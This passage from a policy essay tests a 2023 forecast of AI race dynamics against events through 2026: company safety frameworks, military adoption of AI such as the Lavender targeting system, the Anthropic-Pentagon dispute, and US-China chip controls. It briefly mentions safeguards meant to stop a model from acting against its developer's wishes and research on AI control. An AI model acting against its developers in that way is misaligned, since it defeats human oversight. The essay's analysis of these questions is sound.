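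In both cases, requirements tightened as models became more capable, which the 2023 forecast did not predict. Both companies acted without proof of danger, although they could easily have used an ambiguous result as an excuse to do nothing. But Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and neither company is known to have lost much business over its safeguards. These cases show that a framework can make a company accept moderate costs, but not whether a company would follow its framework if that meant a long delay.

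OpenAI's next major classification led to a dispute. On 5 February 2026, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent the model itself from acting against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had also broken a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

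OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over a long period. It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure this. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it.

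OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a model that can hack but cannot act independently for long is less likely to do serious damage on its own. But the company resolved the ambiguity in favour of launching, even though it could not measure the relevant ability well. In the biological risk cases, OpenAI and Anthropic had treated similar uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards.

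## Whether AI companies and militaries drew together

AI companies' usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, and in 2024 and 2025 several leading companies loosened theirs for armed forces. This does not by itself show that the military half of the 2023 forecast came true, because Hendrycks and colleagues predicted something more specific. They expected militaries to give weapons more autonomy, speed up decisions until commanders could not follow them, let machines retaliate automatically, and so gradually remove people from decisions to kill.

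Military contracts with AI companies are at most a first sign that armies are automating killing. An army can also do this without a frontier model, since a drone needs only a small image-recognition program to follow a truck.

Militaries had also delegated some tasks to machines before the forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a drone that probably hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without an operator, and a drone swarm that Israel used in combat in 2021. They also cited MonsterMind, an American system for blocking cyberattacks automatically, which a 2014 leak suggested might one day strike back by itself. The UN experts who described the Libyan case did not establish that the drone had killed anyone. Confirming the forecast therefore requires evidence that militaries delegated more after 2023.

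### What the companies allowed

| Date | Company | Use it allowed | What it still barred | Rival it gave as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Some national security work | Harming people, destroying property, developing or using weapons | None |
| November 2024 | Meta | Llama for US defence agencies and their contractors | Military use outside this exception | China |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, with Palantir | Analysis of intelligence and defence data | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, malicious hacking | None |
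| December 2024 | OpenAI, with Anduril | Detecting and countering drones | As in January | China |
| February 2025 | Google | Weapons work, which it no longer ruled out | Uses that violate international law or human rights | "Global competition", with no country named |
| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Prototypes for the US military | Whatever each company's own policy barred | Anthropic cited "authoritarian misuse" |

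Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had dropped the second phrase in a rewrite without announcing it. A spokesman first said that OpenAI wanted clear, universal principles, and later added that it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, objected that the old policy explicitly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised compliance with the law. Much military work, including weapons development, is lawful. Two years later, the Pentagon asked AI companies to accept the law as the only limit on its use of their models.

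In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should lead in AI, and suggested logistics, translation and research on civilian harm as suitable military work. Six weeks later it joined Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, in a project on drone defence. Anduril (2024) said the aim was to protect American and allied personnel from attack by drones and other aerial devices. According to The Decoder, the announcement presented the project as part of an "accelerated race" with China.

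OpenAI still banned the development of weapons, so the partnership relied on distinguishing weapons from defences against them. Most people would accept that distinction, but a military has the best reason to let software act alone when it is defending against fast attacks, because a person may have only seconds to respond.

Meta allowed uses closer to combat. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 corporate partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Oracle was using Meta's Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg wrote that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models and get ahead of the United States. Deccan Herald reported that Meta was making an exception to its policy,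 which forbade "military, warfare, nuclear industries" and other uses.

According to GZERO Media, news had emerged days earlier that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the army, had built a military chatbot on Llama 2. Meta objected that this broke its terms. But anyone could download Llama, so Meta's ban on military use stopped only those willing to obey it, and the Pentagon's contractors were more likely to do so than the Chinese army. Meta was probably already talking to its 14 partners when the news broke, so the Chinese chatbot is unlikely to have been its main reason.

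Anthropic had made its own exceptions a few months earlier, letting selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of possible military action in time for diplomacy. In November, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was available to defence and intelligence agencies on Palantir's classified platform, and stressed that officials would keep "their decision-making authorities". Palantir's chief technology officer promised the United States and its allies an "asymmetric AI advantage", though neither company named a rival.

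Google made the largest change to its written policy. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* compared Google's AI principles page with an archived copy and found that the pledge had been removed. In its announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued, much as OpenAI had, that democracies should lead.

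The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, for up to $200 million each. Its notice about OpenAI's contract mentioned both "warfighting" and administrative work. Anthropic planned to build prototypes trained on defence data and to help the military anticipate how adversaries might use AI. OpenAI required all uses to fit its usage policy. By autumn, its *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review.

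The sums were small for these companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year by August 2025, so the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added about 2 percent to that. Military work may have mattered more for the influence and later contracts it could bring.

These companies had all moved closer to the military within 18 months, and any rivals they named were foreign states, never one another. Their stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, because talking about China also helps them sell to the Pentagon. The timing is ambiguous too. Meta and Anthropic made their announcements in the same week, OpenAI followed a month later, and Google followed two months after that. They may have been matching one another, but they may also have been responding to the same customer, since the White House had told national security agencies in October 2024 to adopt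 AI faster.

### How far militaries let machines decide

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, before the forecast. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the directive exempts some systems, including supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships. The Pentagon kept this rule through 2025, which is some evidence against a race, but the rule was permissive enough that a military in a hurry had little need to change it.

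American plans for new weapons fit the forecast better. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, citing China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Ordinary supply and software problems slowed the programme, and it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

American forces used AI in combat mainly to find targets. Schuyler Moore, the technology chief of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped identify targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. People checked the software's suggestions. Her command had also tried a system that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, and found that it often did worse than people. The command held back from delegating these decisions because the system was not good enough, a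 reason that better models would remove.

Ukraine offers the clearest example of an enemy's actions leading to more autonomy. Russian jamming often cut the link between a drone and its pilot in the last seconds before impact. Ukrainian companies responded with software that lets the drone steer itself the rest of the way once the pilot has picked a target on a video feed and locked on. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

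Hendrycks and colleagues had listed jamming as a weakness of remote control that autonomous weapons could overcome, so Ukraine's experience supports their account of why militaries automate. However, the pilot still chose the target, and the machine took over only the steering for the last part of the flight.

The most troubling evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely each man in Gaza was to be a militant. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male.

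The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, but their detailed account of the procedure is hard to reconcile with the denial. If they were right, a single officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of those people would not have been militants.

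On this account, people formally kept the final say but hardly used it, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues described, with leaders stressing human control while phasing it out. But the cause was different, since Hamas had no comparable AI to keep up with and the officers described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. A military can evidently hand over much of a decision to AI without a race. Lavender was also not a frontier model.

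There is no comparable public evidence that any state let AI decide whether to retaliate between 2023 and 2025. The United States and China moved slightly in the other direction on nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never before joined the United States in such a statement. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed human control of nuclear launches as one of their remedies.

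Neither side gave up much. The United States had made human control its policy in 2022 and had repeated it three weeks before the meeting. The statement included no inspections, and Russia was not a party to it. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warning systems that inform it. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a false alarm in 1983, was part of a warning system. If software took over his job, a president could keep full control of the launch and still act on a false alarm.

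Governments had not agreed on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons by the end of 2025. Weapons had become more autonomous, targeting had become faster, and human review in Gaza had apparently become a formality in some cases. The later stages of the forecast, in which machines retaliate and commanders lose control, had not happened.

### The limits Anthropic would not drop

The largest dispute over military use began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's new name for the secretary of defence), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

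Anthropic held out for two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It did not object to most other military work. According to AI Spectrum India, agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and the company supported partially autonomous defence systems. The exceptions Anthropic made for government in 2024 had kept its ban on designing or using weapons, so it had already given up a good part of its earlier policy by the time it insisted on these two restrictions.

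On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had some legitimate concerns. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. A military can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that might say no during an operation. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but the supply chain risk label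 went further.

Two courts saw the matter differently. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government on 27 August, calling the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order left the military free to choose another supplier, but not to tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

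A month later, in a narrower case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems under a 2018 procurement law. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in the news site DefenseScoop that 17 former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling threatened "all defense contractors". The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

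OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives "growing threats from potential adversaries" and a wish to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies as reasons. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but declared three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its safeguards in place and involve its own security-cleared staff. It argued that these terms protected its limits better than Anthropic's original contract had.

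The contract is weaker than the declared limit on weapons. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of every attack, so the clause does not cover all autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on board, which the cloud-only arrangement does not allow. That is a good answer for a drone that has lost its link, but a model in a data centre could still draw up a list of targets for people to approve in 20 seconds each. OpenAI would have to rely on its own safeguards and staff to notice this use.

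OpenAI improved its terms after signing. On 2 March it announced new language that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal may have made these protections easier to obtain by drawing public attention to the subject.

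Anthropic is a partial counterexample to the 2023 claim that careful companies must conform or fall behind. It kept two limits and accepted the loss of its military business, which was a small part of its revenue, and later that year it was preparing to sell shares at an enormous valuation. The label was a bigger threat than the lost contract, because many of Anthropic's potential customers also sell to the Pentagon. Yet Anthropic gave way to competitive pressure on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, when it dropped its pause commitment and cited its rivals as a reason. It might have lost its place at the frontier if it had kept that commitment.

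Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier models out of classified work. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) shows that the change was almost complete in September, shortly after the original 180 days had run out. Needing half a year to replace Anthropic gave the Pentagon some reason to listen to the company, but the Pentagon did not change its decision.

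The dispute was over who sets the limits on a model's use. It doesn't show that the Pentagon had handed a decision to Claude, or planned to. The pressure on Anthropic came from the Pentagon as a customer, and competitors mattered because they gave the Pentagon other suppliers to choose from. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier companies generally shared its limits. If all of them had insisted on putting those limits into their contracts in the same words, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Anthropic.

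## Whether governments turned to a contest for AI dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues expected governments to accept a shared danger rather than let a foreign rival get ahead. Between 2023 and 2025, the United States came close to confirming this prediction when it attacked AI rules in the name of the race, although its decisions on chips are hard to reconcile with an all-out race. China regulated its chatbots even though it was behind, which nearly contradicts the prediction.

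### American policy from Biden to Trump

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, whose first principle was that AI must be "safe and secure". Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI, which for him included building safeguards and promoting them abroad, even with "our competitors". Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated amount for GPT-4, and share the results of their safety tests. They did not have to pass those tests or wait for permission to release a model, so the order would have delayed them very little.

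Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed this policy.

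In his order, Trump objected to barriers to innovation and "engineered social agendas" but did not name China or any other rival. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order on much the same grounds. A party that disliked regulation and considered Biden's order left-wing would probably have repealed it even if American companies had had no foreign competitors.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an international summit in Paris on 11 February. He opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Shivaram 2025, for NPR). The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. He said that the United States led in AI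 and that the administration "plans to keep it that way" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*). But the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes a speech directed mainly at European regulators. Vance objected to Europe's rules because American companies would have to obey them, not because Europe was about to overtake those companies.

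The White House made the race official policy in July, when it declared in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" and had to win it as it had won the space race. Trump's advisers wrote that the United States needed to innovate faster than its competitors and remove unnecessary regulation, and they presented the repeal of Biden's policies as part of that effort. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted this kind of reason, but the White House gave it six months after the repeal, so it is weak evidence of why Trump acted.

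An executive order of 11 December 2025 fits the prediction better, because in it President Trump attacked existing rules and named foreign rivals as the reason. He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order alone could not repeal any state law, and California's law on safety frameworks was still in force two months later, when OpenAI had to defend its compliance.

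### The safety measures that survived

Despite its title, *Winning the Race*, the Action Plan kept some safety work. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former safety institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the White House wanted this enforced rather than left to "voluntary attestation".

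The full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in the legal database AGORA, also includes a DARPA research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The White House conceded in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It planned a hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems and meetings at least twice a year on building better tests.

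Some people who worried about AI risk were pleased with the White House's AI Action Plan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI listed its section on frontier evaluations first among its promising parts (*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counted six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risks.

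The White House justified much of this work by pointing to the competition itself. It argued that the military could make fuller use of AI in dangerous situations if engineers understood it better, and that dangers in American models were a preview of what adversaries would soon have. A government that wants to win can therefore have reasons to pay for safety research. However, Biden's order had required companies to share their test results, while the plan proposed to evaluate models "in partnership with" their developers, who could refuse. Bullock cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

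The plan also defined winning more broadly than reaching AGI first. Trump's advisers thought the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain the most economic and military benefit. They wanted allies to buy American chips, models and software, and they saw large organisations' slow adoption of AI as the main obstacle at home. A country can pursue market share for decades without gambling on one dangerous system, so "race" in the plan does not mean quite what it meant in the 2023 forecasts.

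### DeepSeek and the case against regulation

The idea that regulation would hand the lead to China was familiar well before 2025. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding disputed it in a June 2023 article for Foreign Affairs, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, was then on OpenAI's board. The three argued that the best Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that Chinese developers mostly followed research done elsewhere. They added that American export controls limited those developers' supply of chips and that the Chinese government imposed heavy rules of its own. They concluded that fear of China was a poor reason not to regulate, because the United States could do so without losing its lead.

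On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

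After DeepSeek's success, opponents of regulation could reply to Toner and her co-authors that if the American lead was a few months rather than several years, even a short delay might end it. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

The reply successfully challenges their view that China is far behind, but it weakens their conclusion less, because a rule's effect on the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose the United States is four months ahead and requires three months of testing before each release. If companies keep developing the next model during testing, every American release comes three months later, but the delays don't add up, so the United States would still be a month ahead after ten releases. A rule that barred companies from starting to train the next model until they had finished testing the last one would reduce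 the lead much more, since each delay would push back all the later models. Biden's order did not require either kind of delay.

DeepSeek had also succeeded in a country with stricter rules than the United States. This only partly supports Toner and her co-authors, because China regulated chatbots' answers to the public much more closely than how companies trained their models. The example shows that a developer can catch up even if it has to register its products and censor their answers, but it doesn't show what effect a serious limit on training would have.

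Many people drew the wrong conclusion about chips from the reported cost of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, but the figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just within the American export limits of 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

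### Companies argue from the race

Companies used the same language as the government, often before the government did. On 21 January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI promised the project would "secure American leadership in AI" and help protect national security. Private investors were to provide the money, so the announcement is better evidence of a commercial race encouraged by the government than of one the government was funding itself.

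Dario Amodei gave the most detailed argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January. DeepSeek's low costs did not surprise him, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year. Companies tend to put such savings into smarter models, so chips would matter as much as before. He expected models smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to take millions of chips to build. Both China and the United States would have such models if China could get the chips, but otherwise the United States and its allies might gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead".

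Amodei also made a safety argument for export controls. In April, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that democracies with a clear lead could "spend" part of it on learning how their models work before building more powerful ones. Export controls would then help give them time for this research. But someone has to decide to use the lead this way, and American companies also compete with each other. A two-year lead over China would not let Anthropic wait two years if OpenAI were two months behind it.

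In February the White House asked the public to say by mid-March what its Action Plan should contain, and it received more than 10,000 responses. The largest companies agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China but asked for different policies. OpenAI wanted protection from state laws and the right to train on copyrighted works. It warned that without that right "the race for AI is effectively over". Google also wanted federal rules to replace state rules, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, stronger security at AI companies and government testing of powerful models. Nvidia opposed strict chip controls, arguing that they would lead Chinese customers to buy Chinese chips instead.

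Since a company could cite China both for more regulation and for less, these submissions are weak evidence of what a race would require. Each company asked for measures that suited its business. The chip controls Amodei supported would have limited competitors in China without costing Anthropic any sales there, though he may still have been right to support them. In the final plan, Anthropic got evaluations and export enforcement, OpenAI and Google got pressure on states with burdensome AI laws, and everyone got faster permits for data centres.

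### China's rules and plans

China regulated chatbots while it was behind in developing them. In July 2023, seven agencies issued interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August. A company had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The service also had to uphold "core socialist values". Baidu had unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once it had approval. ChatGPT gained well over a hundred million users in the meantime.

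This looks like an imperfect counterexample to the 2023 forecast. The government held back its own companies while its rival's went ahead, but mainly to protect its political control rather than to guard against a catastrophe. Officials also relaxed the rules before issuing them. An April draft would have held companies responsible for the truth of their training data. Under the July version, they had to take effective steps to improve its quality, and research and products not offered to the public were exempt. Worry about falling behind may have contributed to those changes.

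The government embraced DeepSeek after it released R1. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release and one with Xi Jinping in February. City governments, hospitals and state companies hurried to install the model, which suggests that officials valued it as a tool for the whole economy as well as a sign that China could compete at the frontier.

Chinese policy documents from 2025 support the same conclusion. In April, Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and he warned of unprecedented risks. In August, the State Council set adoption targets for its "AI Plus" programme, under which new AI devices and agents should exceed 70 percent penetration in key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The government set no comparable date for building AGI.

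Through 2025, the public evidence fits a Chinese government that wanted good domestic models and AI in every factory and office better than one that put being first to superintelligence above other goals. Some evidence does point to a race. China had aimed since 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. DeepSeek and Alibaba both named AGI as their goal. But the fund was small compared with what American companies were spending, and it was for an entire industry, not a crash programme to build one system.

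On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan, Li presented China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in Shanghai. He proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan called for open-source sharing, help for poorer countries, shared safety standards and a central role for the United Nations. The contrast with "global dominance" was probably deliberate. China gave up little by proposing this, since a country that cannot buy the best chips gains from sharing, and the plan did not oblige China to slow down. The White House wanted to counter Chinese influence in the same international bodies.

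### Selling chips to a rival

Export controls are a better test than speeches, because they cost American companies sales. Biden's government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. That September, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, rather than try to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The American effort to hold China back therefore began before the forecasts of 2023 and before Biden signed his safety order.

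| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Adds the H800 and other chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory for AI chips and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announces a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
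| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's weaker H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Declines to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspends for a year a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent share | Looser |

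Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term trend since 2022 as a steady expansion of controls "in fits and starts". That is fair for the four years as a whole, but controls loosened in the second half of 2025, when official talk of a race was at its loudest.

The Action Plan called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". Less than five months later, on 8 December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. If they bought 100,000 of them at $30,000 each, the US government's 25% share would be $750 million. A government that expected superhuman AI within a few years, and expected the first country to build it to dominate the world, would be very unlikely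 to let its main rival buy such powerful chips in return for that sum. Three days after the announcement, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, citing the race with adversaries.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the strategy was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology so that they would not build an alternative. This resembles the Action Plan's argument about ecosystems. It makes some sense if the contest is for market share, but much less if computing power decides who builds the most dangerous systems first.

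Trade also explains part of the change. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets and electronics. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes a deal in which China agreed to drop those controls and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of the same truce. The American government was treating technology controls as one of several interests it could trade against each other.

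Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. This left Chinese developers with less computing power in the short run but gave domestic chipmakers customers. The policy suited a long industrial rivalry or a government that feared another cutoff, not a country desperate for computing power. In 2025, neither government acted as if its leaders believed the next two years would decide the contest.

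### The position in late 2026

The United States tightened its policy again a year later with a rule that limits the use of American chips in foreign data centres serving Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies could otherwise get around the existing controls by renting chips over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies above a total processing capacity equal to about 760 H200s, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips will end up in China.

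Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. It was their third meeting of the year, and AI safety had become part of their talks (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Earlier that year, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless planned their first AI talks under Trump for September (Washington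 Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators took the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries agreed at the Washington summit that month to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. In Shenzhen, according to Bessent, the leaders went further and agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, which would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other kinds of force. Beijing's official account was vaguer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes its one line on this, that AI should remain "always under human control", and considers the agreement Bessent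 described the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

Neither Trump nor Xi offered to slow down AI development. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules.

China was meanwhile preparing more AI rules of its own. Thorbecke reports that officials had announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and that a government safety framework published in September added the risk of losing control of AI systems. One analysis of 857 model releases by Chinese developers from 2021 to September 2026 found published safety reports for only 3.6 percent, or about 31. Tencent has since published an 81-page system card that includes outside tests of frontier risks. If Beijing passes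 a strict law and enforces it against China's leading companies, American officials will find it harder to argue that regulating AI in the United States means losing to China.

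## Promises to governments and the work of safety institutes

In 2023, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring companies to test frontier models for catastrophic risks, so both governments asked the companies for promises. If Hendrycks and colleagues were right about competition, companies would keep these promises while that was easy, and drop them once the resulting delays could benefit a rival.

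### What companies and governments promised

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 15 companies, joined by Apple in July 2024 | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Study the risks of frontier AI together |
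| November 2023 | Bletchley testing pledge | Leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments | Work together on testing new models before release |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and hold back models that are too dangerous |

None of these carried a penalty.

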